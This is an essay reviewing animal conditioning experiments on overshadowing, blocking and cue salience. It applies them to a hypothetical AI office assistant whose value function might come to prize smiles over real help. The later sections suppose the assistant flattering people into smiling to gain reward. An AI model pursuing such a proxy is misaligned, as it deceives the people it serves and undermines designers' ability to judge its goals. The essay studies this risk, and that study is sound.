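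A light can overshadow a tone even when the light is only part of the apparatus. Pigeons that learn to peck a lit key while a tone plays tend to peck almost as much when the pitch changes, which suggests that the tone has little control over their pecking. When pigeons are trained and tested in a completely dark chamber, their pecking depends more on the pitch. The tone could evidently control their behaviour, but the lit key prevented it from doing so in the other birds.

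Together with Miles's result, this means that sound and light have no fixed ranking, even for pigeons pecking a key for food. The ranking depends on the particular difference the animal has to detect. For the office assistant, the equivalent question would be whether the system can tell smiling from not smiling more clearly than it can tell a person who got help from one who did not.

### A magnetic field and a light

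*Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task* (Ziegenbalg, Güntürkün and Winklhofer, 2025) reports an extreme result. Zebrafish were tested one at a time in a tank with a low hurdle in the middle. When a signal came on, the fish had ten seconds to swim over the hurdle and avoid a series of mild electric pulses. For ten of the fish, the signal was a green light and a slowly oscillating magnetic field, which always came on together. The field was weak (0.015 millitesla) for half of these fish and stronger (0.06 millitesla) for the other half.

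Eight of the ten fish learned to avoid the pulses. Ziegenbalg and colleagues then tested them without pulses and occasionally presented one part of the signal alone. All eight crossed in more than two thirds of their trials with the light alone. With the magnetic field alone, seven did not cross significantly more often than they did between trials. The eighth crossed in only four of 16 trials, but that was more than its very low rate between trials.

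This looks like total overshadowing, and Ziegenbalg and colleagues describe it that way, but they did not train any fish on the magnetic field alone. The field might have been a poor cue even without the light. An earlier study had found that zebrafish learn to avoid shock more readily with a visual signal than with a magnetic one. Ziegenbalg and colleagues also suggest that small fish have evolved to flee from sudden visual changes, which may mean a predator, whereas the Earth's magnetic field rarely changes quickly. However, researchers have trained several other species of fish to respond to magnetic signals alone, so zebrafish may be able to learn this too.

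In the control group, fish trained only with the light crossed in 83% of their test trials. Fish trained with both the light and the magnetic field were also tested with the light alone. They crossed in 86% of those trials if the field had been weak in training, and in 91% if it had been stronger. The light, much like the more salient cue in Mackintosh's first experiment, therefore seems not to have been overshadowed.

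Although the magnetic field gained no control, it still affected performance. Fish with the stronger field crossed in about 92% of trials with the light alone but in about 83% of trials with both cues. They also needed 10.6 sessions on average to learn the task, compared with 6.9 for fish trained with the light alone. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts faster learning with two valid cues, because together they should reduce the prediction error faster than one. Kamin's rats matched this prediction more closely. They learned faster with the light and loud noise together than with either alone, though the soft noise made no difference.

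Ziegenbalg and colleagues think that the field distracted the fish from the light. The evidence that fish responded less to the pair is fairly good, since the same fish took both kinds of test. The evidence for slower learning is weak, because the light-only and stronger-field averages each cover only five fish and the difference between them barely reached statistical significance. The averages also exclude one fish that never learned the task. It was in the light-only group, and including it would have made that group look slower.

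### When the more salient cue loses

Salience can depend on the outcome as well as the cue. Ziegenbalg and colleagues cite work in which pigeons learned about a light and a sound together. The light dominated when the birds worked for food, and the sound dominated when they were avoiding something unpleasant. The share formula can describe both results only if the saliences of the light and the sound change between tasks. The special relation between taste and illness is a better-known example.

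Earlier training can also matter more than salience. In Kamin's main blocking experiment, rats had 16 trials with the loud noise alone before eight trials with the noise and the light together. Their suppression ratio for the light was 0.45, compared with 0.05 for rats given only the eight combined trials. The light was the stronger cue when both were new, but rats already trained on the noise feared the light no more than rats that had never seen it followed by a shock.

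Kamin obtained the same complete blocking when he trained rats on the light first. If he stopped the first stage before learning was complete, the second cue gained some strength, and blocking varied smoothly with the amount of earlier training. He largely prevented blocking of the light by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when he added the light to the noise, which brought the ratio for the light down to 0.14. The noise no longer predicted the full shock, so the rats still had something to learn.

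Cues of high biological significance are a related exception, because they resist overshadowing. Such cues already produce a strong response, either by nature or because the animal has learned that they precede something important. The formula can explain the learned cases if the cue begins with some associative strength, which adding a new cue does not remove. This may be why one of Pavlov's dogs showed no overshadowing after learning about each cue separately before they appeared together. Cues that are significant by nature are harder to explain, because they need not begin with any learned strength. They could be very salient, but then saying that they resist overshadowing adds little to the salience rule.

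The clearest exception is potentiation, in which adding a second cue makes an animal learn more about a weak one. *Cue Competition & Extinction Effects*, a chapter in the textbook *Psychology of Learning*, describes a 1979 experiment by Rusiniak, Hankins, Garcia and Brett. They gave one group of rats a weak odour and another group the same odour together with a strong new flavour, then made both groups ill. The rats given both cues developed the stronger aversion to the odour, whereas overshadowing predicts a weaker one because the flavour should have taken most of the associative strength.

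No choice of saliences can make the share formula produce this result, because a new companion can only reduce the prediction error left for the weaker cue. The Rescorla-Wagner model lets a companion help if it already predicts that the outcome will not occur, since the outcome is then more surprising, but a new flavour predicts nothing. The chapter's explanation is that smell and taste naturally occur together in food, so an animal benefits from learning about both, and the taste draws attention to the odour. Another possibility is that the rats also learned to associate the odour with the flavour, and avoided the odour partly because it reminded them of a flavour they had learned to dislike.

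Cues can still compete when the outcome is illness, despite potentiation. The same chapter describes a 1980 study in which Bernstein and Webster gave cancer patients Mapletoff-flavoured ice cream after breakfast and before chemotherapy, which causes nausea. The patients later ate less of the ice cream, but it protected them from developing aversions to the breakfast foods. The chapter presents the study as an application of blocking, but overshadowing seems the better name because, as the chapter describes it, the patients had no earlier training with the ice cream. The ice cream may have been the stronger cue because it was probably less familiar than breakfast, or because the patients ate it closer to the onset of nausea.

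The salience rule therefore holds fairly generally for cues that are new to the animal, begin training together and differ a lot in salience. Under those conditions the more salient cue has overshadowed the other in dogs, rats and pigeons, and probably in fish. The rule is useful for prediction only if the experimenter measures salience independently, as Kamin did by training separate groups on each cue with the same outcome. Even then, it more reliably predicts which cue will be overshadowed than how much less the animal will learn about each. Kamin's results with a light and a loud noise show that a small difference in learning speed can be a poor guide to how much animals will learn about each cue when the two are trained together.

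## Is the weaker cue not learned, not expressed or not recognised?

A rat that barely reacts to the dim light may have learned little about it. The Rescorla-Wagner, Mackintosh and Pearce-Hall theories all explain overshadowing this way. But a weak reaction has at least two other possible explanations. The rat may have learned that the light precedes the shock, but what it learned about the noise may keep it from showing this during the test. Or it may have learned about the noise and the light as a single event that the light alone doesn't closely resemble.

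### Three explanations and their predictions

If the rat has a learning deficit, the light's associative strength is simply low, such as the 0.2 that the share formula gives.

According to the comparator hypothesis, which Ralph Miller and his colleagues proposed in the 1980s, the rat learns about each cue without competition. *Cue competition as a retrieval deficit* (Denniston, Savastano and colleagues, 2003) describes three links that form during training: from the light to the shock, from the light to the noise, and from the noise to the shock. At the test, the light activates the rat's memory of the shock both directly and indirectly, by reminding the rat of the noise. The strength of the indirect route is the product of its two links, and the rat reacts to the light only to the extent that the direct route is strong relative to the indirect one.

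Suppose each cue gains strength as if the rat had met it alone. After 20 trials, with the saliences used earlier, the link from light to shock is 0.64 and the link from noise to shock is 0.99. If the link between the light and the noise is 0.8, the indirect route from light through noise to shock has a strength of 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.79. This is more than the direct link of 0.64, so the rat hardly reacts to the light. The rat still reacts to the noise because the direct link from noise to shock is 0.99, while the indirect route through the light is only 0.8 × 0.64 = 0.51.

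Pearce's configural theory of 1987 has no competition between cues either. The rat associates the shock with the whole compound of noise and light, and responds to anything else according to its similarity to the compound. Psychologists call this loss of responding generalisation decrement. Suppose a cue's similarity to the compound is its share of the compound's total salience. If the noise has a salience of 0.4 and the light 0.1, a rat that fully expects the shock after the compound would respond to the noise with a strength of 0.8 and to the light with a strength of 0.2. The share formula gives the same values, so testing each cue alone can't distinguish this explanation from a learning deficit.

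Extinction can help distinguish these explanations. The experimenter repeatedly presents the noise without the shock until the rat stops fearing it, then tests the light. A second approach is to train the rats for just one trial. The table gives the predictions for a light trained together with a noise.

| Explanation | Response to the light after extinction of the noise | Response to the light after one training trial |
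|---|---|---|
| Learning deficit | Still weak | Same as for a light trained alone |
| Comparator hypothesis | Stronger | Weaker than for a light trained alone, if the two cues become linked quickly |
| Configural theory | Still weak, possibly weaker | Weaker than for a light trained alone |

In the comparator example, extinction might weaken the noise-shock link to 0.1. The indirect route would then be only 0.08, so the rat should fear the light even without further experience of it.

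### Recovery after extinction

Kaufman and Bolles reported this kind of recovery in 1981, and Matzel, Schachtman and Miller did so in 1985. *Covariation in conditioned response strength between stimuli trained in compound* (Matzel, Shuster and Miller, 1987) describes the recovery in the 1985 experiments as only moderate. It occurred after extinction of the overshadowing cue but not after extinction of another cue that had preceded the same shock.

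In their first experiment, Matzel and colleagues gave thirsty rats eight trials of a ten-second tone, with a flashing light added for the last five seconds, followed by a shock. One group then heard the tone 48 times without a shock (extinction). The researchers measured fear by how long the rats took to complete 25 licks at a water tube with the light on. The tone overshadowed the light in rats without extinction, but rats in the extinction group feared the light about as much as rats trained without the tone. However, each group had only eight rats, and salience probably did not cause the overshadowing. The tone and the light were about equally salient when they lasted equally long, and Matzel and colleagues attributed the overshadowing to the timing of the two cues.

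Denniston and colleagues used cues that did differ in salience, and a better control for extinction. Each overshadowing group learned about two pairs of cues, for example a flashing light with clicks and a high tone with white noise, where the light and the tone were more salient. After eight shocks with each pair, one group had 216 presentations of the flashing light alone and another had 216 of the high tone alone. The rats given the light alone feared the clicks more than the rats given the tone alone. Since both groups had the same amount of extinction, the difference must have depended on whether the extinguished cue was the one that had accompanied the clicks. Each group started with 12 rats, and the result was statistically significant but not overwhelming.

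A larger second experiment, with 24 rats per group, tested whether the clicks could make another cue frightening. After the extinction phase, the rats were given four pairings of a new low tone followed by the clicks, without a shock. Rauhut, McPhee and Ayres had found in 1999 that an overshadowed cue does not pass on fear in this way, and took this as evidence of a learning deficit. Denniston and colleagues found the same in rats that had extinction with the unrelated cue. But rats that had extinction with the flashing light came to fear the low tone, and their fear was not significantly weaker than that of the control rats.

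This evidence rules out the original Rescorla-Wagner model as a complete explanation, but it doesn't rule out every learning deficit, because the rats might learn about the weaker cue during the extinction phase. Van Hamme and Wasserman proposed a rule in 1994 that allows this. They kept the Rescorla-Wagner equation but gave a negative salience to any absent cue that the animal associates with a cue that is present. Suppose the noise has a strength of 0.8 and the light 0.2, and the noise occurs without a shock. The error is −0.8, so if the noise has a salience of 0.4 and β is 0.5, the noise loses 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the absent light has a salience of −0.1, it gains −0.1 × 0.5 × −0.8 = 0.04. By the time the noise has lost all its strength, the light has gained 0.2, which doubles its strength.

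Denniston and colleagues designed their last experiment to separate Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule from the comparator hypothesis. They first let one cue overshadow another, then trained the overshadowed cue together with a new cue. The overshadowed cue did not block the new one. After they extinguished the original overshadowing cue, the animals responded less to the new cue, as if the overshadowed cue could now block it. The comparator hypothesis predicts this, provided that the comparison affects what the animal retrieves from memory and not just its final response. Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule does not predict it, because under that rule extinction changes only absent cues that have occurred with the extinguished cue, and the new cue never had.

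Other procedures can also restore the response. In *Counterconditioning of an Overshadowed Cue Attenuates Overshadowing*, Blaisdell, Denniston and colleagues (2000) first taught rats that a sound signalled sweet saccharin. Some rats then received a flashing light and clicks together before a shock. Next, the researchers played the clicks before the saccharin signal six times for one group, and before an irrelevant sound for another. Rats in the first group later showed more fear of the clicks, even though saccharin is pleasant. The effect was smaller if the researchers had extinguished the saccharin signal beforehand.

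The result is hard to explain as new learning about the shock. The clicks occurred without a shock on those six trials, so both the original Rescorla-Wagner rule and the 1994 revision would reduce their strength. But the comparator hypothesis also needs the extra assumption that animals process a cue more fully at the test if it has become important to them for any reason.

In *Reminder-induced recovery of associations to an overshadowed stimulus*, rats were shown the overshadowed light again outside the place where they had been trained, and afterwards feared it more. This would be surprising if they had learned almost nothing about the light.

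The comparator hypothesis also has problems, including some found by the laboratory that developed it. If weakening one cue increases the response to its companion, strengthening it should reduce that response. Matzel and colleagues tested this by giving rats eight further pairings of the overshadowed light with a shock. The rats feared the tone as much as before, and another experiment with simultaneous cues gave the same result. Van Hamme and Wasserman's rule has the same problem, because it also predicts that an absent cue will lose strength when its companion gains it.

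### Experiments without recovery

Several experiments have found no recovery. Holland (1999) ran seven experiments in which hungry rats learned about cues for food. Extinction of the stronger cue either had no effect on responding to the weaker one or reduced it.

Denniston and colleagues object that Holland did not control for generalisation decrement. If his rats reacted to the weaker cue because it resembled the compound, extinguishing the stronger cue could have reduced that reaction further. They admit that their own experiments lacked the same control, but say that generalisation decrement would not produce the recovery they found. This is a reasonable defence of their results, but it doesn't show that Holland's rats knew more about the weaker cue than their behaviour showed.

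An experiment with illness had a similar result. Schachtman, Kasprow and colleagues (1992), in *Extinction of the overshadowing CS after overshadowing in conditioned taste aversion*, gave rats one flavour, then another 40 minutes later, and then an injection that made them ill. The second flavour overshadowed the first. During extinction, the rats' intake of the second flavour rose from 1.7 ml to 11 ml by the fifth day, so they had clearly lost their aversion to it. Their aversion to the first flavour did not change. The result was the same with four conditioning trials as with one.

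When Schachtman and colleagues mixed the two flavours in one drink, extinguishing the rats' aversion to the overshadowing flavour also weakened their aversion to the overshadowed one, the opposite of recovery. The researchers suggest that the rats had associated the flavours with each other. A rat might then avoid the overshadowed flavour partly because it was a reminder of the other, and this reason would disappear once the other flavour was harmless. Schachtman was also an author of the 1985 paper that reported recovery.

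Aaron Blaisdell has also published results on both sides. In *Spatial Overshadowing in Pigeons*, Wong, Leising and Blaisdell (2016) trained pigeons to find a hidden target in a row of eight squares on a touchscreen. One coloured landmark was next to the target and another was one square further away. The nearer landmark overshadowed the farther one. Extinguishing the nearer landmark, or retraining it with a target in a different place, did not improve the birds' use of the farther one. Wong and colleagues therefore favoured a learning deficit as the explanation in this task, although the experiments were small (the first had four birds).

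Wong and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory that also counts against configural theory. Pigeons learned to use a single landmark, and the researchers then tested them with an unfamiliar landmark added between it and the target. Under Pearce's theory, adding a cue at the test should disrupt responding as much as removing one. Removing the nearer landmark from a trained pair made the birds search poorly, but adding an unfamiliar one did not.

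It isn't clear why recovery occurs in some experiments and not in others. Schachtman and colleagues noted that it had appeared only in studies of fear with cues such as tones and lights, but that no longer fully explains the difference. Denniston and colleagues list related results in rats working for a reward and in people judging causes. Sawa and Blaisdell report in *CS-reminder induced recovery from overshadowing in an appetitive Pavlovian preparation* that a reminder restored the response in a task with a pleasant outcome.

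The amount of extinction may be part of the answer. In *Recovery from blocking achieved by extinguishing the blocking CS*, 200 extinction trials reduced blocking when all the training took place in one phase but not when it took place in two. But Matzel and colleagues found almost complete recovery after only 48 brief presentations. In the taste experiments, the rats lost their aversion to the stronger flavour without any recovery of the aversion to the weaker one, so more extinction would probably not have changed the result.

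### Overshadowing after a single trial

The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no overshadowing after one trial, because neither cue predicts the outcome yet. Mackintosh's theory does too, because an animal can't start ignoring the worse predictor until it has seen how well each cue predicts the outcome.

Nevertheless, overshadowing can occur after one trial. Mackintosh and Reese reported it in 1979, as did at least three other papers from the 1970s and 1980s. The first taste experiment by Schachtman and colleagues is a clear example. Rats given a second flavour before their single illness had a weaker aversion to the first flavour, later drinking significantly more of it than rats given water instead of the second flavour.

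The usual explanation is that the stronger cue distracts the animal, so it learns less about the weaker one. This is still a learning deficit, but it requires the noise to lower the light's salience immediately. If the noise halved that salience from 0.1 to 0.05, the light would gain 0.025 of associative strength on the first trial instead of 0.05, before prediction error could create any competition.

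Cole and colleagues (1999), in *Recovery from one-trial overshadowing*, restored responding to the weaker cue after one-trial overshadowing, either by extinguishing the stronger cue or by briefly presenting the weaker one as a reminder. This is evidence against distraction as the whole explanation, because an animal too distracted to learn about the weaker cue would have had little to recover. Cole and colleagues concluded that competition between cues is at least partly a failure to express what the animal has learned. However, there was no recovery after a single trial in the taste experiment, so the disagreement extends to one-trial overshadowing.

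One-trial overshadowing is also slightly hard for the comparator hypothesis to explain because, in Denniston and colleagues' experience, the comparison often needs some minimum number of trials before it affects behaviour. Configural theory does not have this problem, since the light differs from the compound as much after one trial as after a hundred.

It is also unclear whether overshadowing grows with more training. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts that it does. *Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure* cites three earlier studies that suggest fewer trials may instead promote competition between cues. The paper's own experiments up to that point had found no effect of the number of trials.

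I don't think this evidence is strong enough to justify choosing one explanation. A learning deficit probably accounts for part of overshadowing, but some rats in fear experiments had clearly learned more about the weaker cue than they showed.

### What each explanation would mean for a value function

Suppose the office assistant makes little effort to help when its designers test it with the camera off. If the cause is a learning deficit, its concept of help has acquired little value. Removing the value of smiles would then leave the assistant with little motivation to seek smiles or to help.

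If the value of help is stored but masked, the same test would underestimate what the assistant has learned. The assistant would already place substantial value on help, but the value it places on smiles would suppress this whenever it evaluates a plan. Leaving smiles unrewarded could then make it more helpful without any new reward for helping. The designers would also have to be careful about judging its goals from its behaviour, because a change in the value of one concept could reveal the value of another.

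If configural theory is right, the assistant values the whole situation in which someone gets help and smiles. Helping someone off camera and flattering someone into a smile each partly resemble that situation. If smiles are the more salient part, flattery resembles the original situation more closely. The designers would still see proxy capture, even though the assistant had not learned separate values for help and smiles.

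An ordinary value function that learns from prediction errors behaves as though it had a learning deficit. The linear predictor described earlier ended up rating the smile at 0.9 and help at 0.1. If the assistant now sees a smile while its concept of help is inactive, and gets no reward, then with a learning rate of 0.05 and an activity of 3, the smile's weight falls by 0.05 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.135, from 0.3 to 0.165. This lowers the smile's rating to about 0.5. The weight for help changes in proportion to the activity of that concept, which is zero, so help stays at 0.1 however many unrewarded smiles follow.

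In a simple predictor of reward, an absent smile also can't mask the value of help. The predictor adds up the contributions of the active concepts, and a smile that isn't part of the current thought contributes nothing. Masking would require a further step that recalled the smile and compared its value with that of help. A brain-like AGI might have such a step if it copied whatever produces recovery in rats, but nobody has established what that is.

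The result changes if a smile activates the assistant's concept of help. Suppose every unrewarded smile activates it at 0.5. Both weights then fall, and the weight for help settles at about 0.05, half its earlier value. This resembles the experiments with mixed flavours, in which extinguishing the aversion to one flavour also weakened the aversion to the other.

A network with more layers can also learn partly as configural theory describes, because it may contain a unit that is active only when help and a smile occur together. If that unit has an activity of 3, the squared activities of the smile, help and the combination are 9, 1 and 9. If the weights start at zero, these three end up with 9/19, 1/19 and 9/19 of the total value. The network would then assign a value of about 0.47 to a smile alone and about 0.05 to help alone, and would add the rest only when both were present.

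## What would make a concept salient to a value function?

The earlier calculation, based on squared activity, assumed that the office assistant's concept of a smile was three times as active as its concept of help. An experimenter can make a noise more salient by turning up the volume, but help has no volume or brightness, and the assistant has to infer it from what the person asked for and what happened next. If salience depended on physical intensity, it would be hard to say how salient an inferred concept is.

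### Equally loud sounds in the mouse brain

An experiment with mice suggests that a cue's salience depends on how much activity it produces in the brain. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* (Ceballo, Bourg and colleagues, 2019) used three 70-millisecond sounds with the same average sound pressure (73 decibels) but different mixtures of frequencies. Six mice learned to lick a spout for water after any of the three. When the researchers lowered the volume, the mice missed more sounds, but no sound was significantly harder to detect than the others.

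The researchers then measured the response of the auditory cortex, the brain region that processes sound. They recorded 15,511 neurons in six mice, using a protein that glows when calcium rises in a neuron, a sign that the neuron is firing. One sound produced half as much activity as the second and less than half as much as the third. It also activated fewer neurons (18%, compared with 24% and 25%).

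Ceballo and colleagues next tested learning speed. Other mice earned water by licking after one sound, but licking after a second sound brought only an eight-second wait. The mice soon licked reliably after the first sound but took longer to learn to hold back after the second, so their learning speed depended mainly on the second sound. The experiment used 72 mice and five pairs of sounds, including noises that rose or fell in volume. For each pair, the researchers swapped the roles of the two sounds for some of the mice.

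Mice learned more slowly when the sound that meant "don't lick" evoked the weaker cortical response. The difference appeared in the steep part of the learning curve, between 20% and 80% of the best performance. The time the mice took to start improving did not differ consistently.

Some other property of the sounds could explain this result. Ceballo and colleagues calculate that an unrelated property would match the cortical response in all five pairs only about 3% of the time. Three of the pairs came from the same three sounds, so they are not fully independent, but allowing for this raises the figure to only about 4%.

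### Changing the activity directly

The last experiment avoided this problem by leaving out sound. Ceballo and colleagues used mice whose cortical neurons fire in response to blue light, and projected spots of light onto the auditory cortex through a window in the skull. The signal to lick was a "go" spot plus a common spot, and the signal not to lick was a "no-go" spot plus the same common spot. In one group, the go spot was twice as wide as the other two, and in another group the no-go spot was. The wide spot activated about 2.5 times as many neurons as a narrow one.

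Once the mice had learned to perform the task with about 95% accuracy, the researchers occasionally presented the common spot alone. Mice trained with a wide no-go spot licked on 84% of these trials, but mice trained with a wide go spot licked on only 2%. In the second group, licking had apparently come to depend entirely on the wide go spot.

This differs from ordinary overshadowing because the cues were not equally valid. The common spot appeared on every trial, whereas the go spot appeared only when licking would earn water. But this was true in both groups, so the difference between them must come from the size of the spots.

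The linear predictor described earlier gives the same reversal. Suppose the wide spot has an activity of 2 and the others have 1, and licking is worth +1 after the go signal and −1 after the no-go signal. If the weights start at zero, the common spot ends with a value of −1/3 when the go spot is wide and +1/3 when the no-go spot is wide. When all three spots have equal activity, it ends at 0.

However, the width of the spots did not significantly affect learning speed. The mice needed an average of 212 trials with a wide no-go spot and 260 with a wide go spot, and individual mice varied a lot. Ceballo and colleagues explain this with a model in which a connection changes in proportion to both its existing strength and the activity it carries. The mice had already learned to lick for water after the go spot and the common spot together, so the common spot probably began the main task with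 strong connections.

In this model, strong existing connections can make up for weak activity. Ceballo and colleagues give the example of a mouse pup's calls, which are extremely salient to its mother but produce little activity in her cortex. An inferred concept could therefore be salient if it is very active in the signals that reach the value function or already has strong connections there, even if it doesn't correspond to anything bright or loud.

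### Emotional pictures

A cue's emotional significance can also affect how much people learn about it. Zhu, Radulescu and Bennett (2024), in *Emotional Overshadowing*, showed people flashcards with two pictures on the front and asked them to guess whether the back had a blue square or a yellow triangle. Each card had one shape on the back on 80% of trials and the other on 20%. The four cards paired a pleasant picture with a neutral one, an unpleasant picture with a neutral one, a pleasant picture with an unpleasant one, and a neutral picture with another neutral one. After 30 trials with each card, participants saw the pictures separately and estimated how likely each shape was.

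In a first study with 44 people and a preregistered replication with 168, participants saw cards that each paired two pictures. When one picture was emotional and the other neutral, they were more confident about what the emotional one predicted, whether it was pleasant or unpleasant. Their confidence did not differ between two neutral pictures, or between a pleasant picture and an unpleasant one.

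The effects were small, especially in the replication. The coefficient for the pleasantness of a picture shrank from 0.06 to 0.02 on the pleasant-neutral card and from −0.07 to −0.03 on the unpleasant-neutral card. A change of 0.02 on this confidence scale equals one percentage point in a participant's estimate.

Zhu and colleagues think the emotional pictures attracted more attention, but they did not measure attention or control for simple visual differences between the pictures, such as edge density. The study also had no condition in which participants learned about one picture on its own, so it doesn't show how much the emotional picture reduced learning about the neutral one.

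A smile might have an advantage over help for the same reason, but it may be a salient cue for some outcomes and a poor one for others. Zhu and colleagues also describe two experiments by Lanzetta and Orr in which the outcome was an electric shock. Angry faces overshadowed a neutral tone, as expected, but the tone overshadowed happy faces.

### Taste, light and sound

The best-known evidence that salience depends on the outcome comes from rats. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, had rats drink flavoured water from a spout that set off a light and a noise when licked. Some rats then received a shock, and others a toxin or X-rays that made them ill. The shocked rats later avoided the light and noise but not the flavour, and the ill rats did the reverse. Garcia (1981) reports the same pattern with food pellets, which rats avoided by size after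 shock and by taste after illness. *Classical Conditioning* retells a human example from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who fell ill with flu after eating steak with béarnaise sauce. Afterwards he couldn't stand the sauce, even though he knew it had not made him ill.

A single scale of salience can't explain these results. As Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, if taste were simply more salient than light and noise, it should have dominated with both outcomes.

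The original experiment lacked control groups, and its results might not have depended on learned associations. Miller and Domjan later found that a recent shock makes rats wary of unfamiliar lights and sounds for a short time, while illness makes them wary of unfamiliar tastes. To rule out this wariness as the explanation, they gave rats a single trial with either a light or a taste, followed by shock or illness. The next day, each rat received the other unpleasant event without the cue, so all these rats had experienced both shock and illness. When tested several days later, the rats almost completely avoided a light that had preceded shock and a taste that had preceded illness. They showed no sign of having learned to associate light with illness or taste with shock.

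Each of these rats learned about only one cue, so competition between cues can't explain the difference. In *Stimulus-reinforcer interactions in Pavlovian conditioning of pigeons*, Shapiro, Jacobs and LoLordo (1980) similarly found that a red light was an effective cue for food and a tone for shock, whether the pigeons learned about the two cues together or separately. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, each cue would need a different α for each outcome.

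Even knowing the kind of outcome may not be enough to predict which cue will dominate. Weiss and Panlilio (2015), in *Hedonics and the "Selective Associations"*, argue that a light dominates when the period with both cues is better than the period without them, and that a tone gains control when the period with both cues is worse. In one of their experiments, two groups of rats pressed a lever to postpone shocks while a tone and a light were on. Both groups had the same schedule and received the same number of shocks during the cues.

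The groups differed in what happened when the cues were off. For one group this time was safe, so the tone and light marked the worse period. When the researchers later tested each cue alone, almost 80% of this group's responses came during the tone. The other group received unavoidable shocks while the cues were off, and an extra shock for pressing the lever. For these rats the cues marked the better period, and the light gained almost complete control of their responding.

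A version with food and no shocks gave a similar but weaker result. Rats that received all their food while the tone and light were on made 65% of their test responses to the light, compared with 40% for rats that received all their food while the cues were off. Each group had only five rats, but their scores did not overlap. In pigeons, the tone also gained control when all the food came while the cues were off, but it did not overtake the light.

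Byrnes's account could allow for biases like these because each Thought Assessor has its own inputs. A predictor of nausea would learn more readily about tastes if it received strong signals from taste and weak ones from vision. Designers might use this by restricting a value function's inputs. But the linear predictor has no such bias unless someone builds it in. The rats' preference for a light when things are going well therefore gives no reason to expect an AGI to favour a visible smile.

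### Learning about something absent

The cues so far have all been things the animal could sense. Peter Holland's work is closer to the case of an inferred concept. In *Amount of training effects in representation-mediated food aversion learning*, Holland (2005) taught rats that a signal meant food pellets, then paired the signal with a toxin. The rats later avoided the pellets, even though the signal, not the food, had preceded the illness. The usual explanation is that the signal activated the rats' memory of the food, and the memory became associated with illness.

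An active representation can also affect learning about other cues. A flavour often strengthens learning about an odour. Holland (2006), in *Limitations on representation-mediated potentiation of flavor or odor aversions*, recalls his earlier finding that a sound or smell previously paired with the flavour can sometimes do the same.

These results make it plausible that the assistant's concept of help could gain value even when the assistant sees no direct evidence that anyone has been helped. But Holland's rats acquired the aversion to the pellets only if they had little training with the signal and the food. After extended training, pairing the signal with the toxin did not change how much food they ate. The rats knew the relation between signal and food better by then, so a more experienced learner does not necessarily assign more credit to the things it infers. Food pellets are also much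 more concrete than help.

### Comparing a smile with help

Whether the smile is more salient than help probably depends on at least four things: how active each concept is, when it is active relative to the reward, how reliably the assistant detects it, and how often the assistant attends to it.

A visible face drives activity in the visual system for as long as it is in view, whereas help might be only a weakly active inference. But the wide spot in the mouse experiment dominated because it activated more neurons, so the number of active units matters too. In an assistant with a mature world-model, a successful search for a lost file could activate many concepts related to help, such as the person's request and the problem being solved. Together these could gain as much value as a single, more active smile concept. Some of that value might still go to another proxy, for example if one of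 the concepts were that a file is open on the screen.

The smile has an advantage in timing. The camera triggers the reward when it detects a smile, so the smile is there when the reward arrives. The help may have come several minutes earlier, or may not be certain until a month later. However, credit assignment depends on when the concept is active, which may differ from when the event happens. When the assistant sees the smile, it might conclude that it has helped, because a smile is good evidence of help. Both concepts would then be active in time for the reward.

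A delay before the reward might favour the less salient concept. In *Potentiation and Overshadowing in Pavlovian Fear Conditioning*, a more salient cue overshadowed a less salient one when both lasted until the outcome, but strengthened learning about the less salient cue when there was a gap. A reward from a smile detector, though, would normally come with little or no delay.

Reliability matters differently because it can determine which concept eventually gains all the value. Suppose both concepts have an activity of 1 when present. The assistant notices the smile every time the reward arrives, but recognises that it has helped only four times out of five. The fifth time, the smile is the only concept available to predict the reward. In the linear predictor, the concept of help gains some value at first and then loses it. With enough training, the smile ends with a value of 1 and help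 with a value of 0, however active the concept of help is when it is present.

The reverse could happen if the assistant always recognised when it had helped but missed one in five of the smiles that triggered the reward. This might be possible if the reward camera had a better view of people's faces than the assistant did. But if the assistant receives the same pictures as the reward code, it will probably detect smiles at least as reliably as help.

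Attention is harder to judge. Blaisdell and colleagues suggest that cues of high biological significance probably activate their representations especially easily, and a smile matters to people for social reasons. An AGI might not share this interest in faces. It might spend ten minutes thinking about how to find a file and two seconds looking at the person who asked for it. But in Byrnes's first approximation, credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives, so the brief look could matter more than the search if the reward arrives during it.

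For a reward triggered by a camera, the smile probably has the advantage in timing and reliability, while strength of activity and attention could favour either concept. None of the experiments described here measured the activity of a percept and an abstract concept as they competed for credit. Ceballo and colleagues compared sounds with sounds and spots of light with spots of light, and the people in Zhu's experiments learned about pairs of pictures. Holland's rats learned about absent food, but his results don't show how active their memory of it was.

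Researchers could start with a small reinforcement-learning agent that can recognise both smiles and successful help. They would record how active each concept is in the value function's inputs when the reward arrives. They would also train separate copies of the agent, each with only one of the two concepts available to its value function. If the copies with only the help concept learned as fast as those with only the smile concept, the assumption that the smile is three times as active would look doubtful, at least for that agent.

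## When a hand-coded reward fires, would the obvious proxy win?

The obvious proxy would probably win if the reward code responds to it directly, but overshadowing may be only part of the reason. There doesn't seem to be any published work that applies overshadowing itself to the goals of an AI. Byrnes links his account of learning to blocking, and other writers have argued about which concepts a value function would pick up first. Anyone who wants to argue from overshadowing has to assemble the argument from those parts and the conditioning experiments. For the office assistant, it goes like this:

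1. When the reward arrives, the concepts of a smile and of help are both active.
2. The two concepts share one prediction error.
3. The smile is more salient than help.
4. The smile therefore gains most of the value.
5. Where smiles and help come apart, the assistant pursues smiles.

A comment under *Reward function design* (2025) points out that a reward function has to be executable code, whereas people usually state the motivation they want in ordinary language. However carefully the designers describe help, someone still has to work out which variables in a learned world-model correspond to a human, or to what that human wants.

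### How credit assignment works in Byrnes's account

Byrnes's first approximation is that whatever thought is active when the reward arrives gets the credit. Byrnes expects this because the value function learns by supervised learning, in which a predictor guesses, receives the right answer (here, the reward) and adjusts the connections from its active inputs. For the assistant, the active thought might combine the lost file, the person who asked for it and that person's smile.

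Byrnes calls credit assignment a dumb algorithm. Someone who wins a prize may come to feel good about their hard work or about their lucky underwear, and they can't choose which. A Thought Assessor can credit only the inputs it receives, which may be why rats link nausea with tastes.

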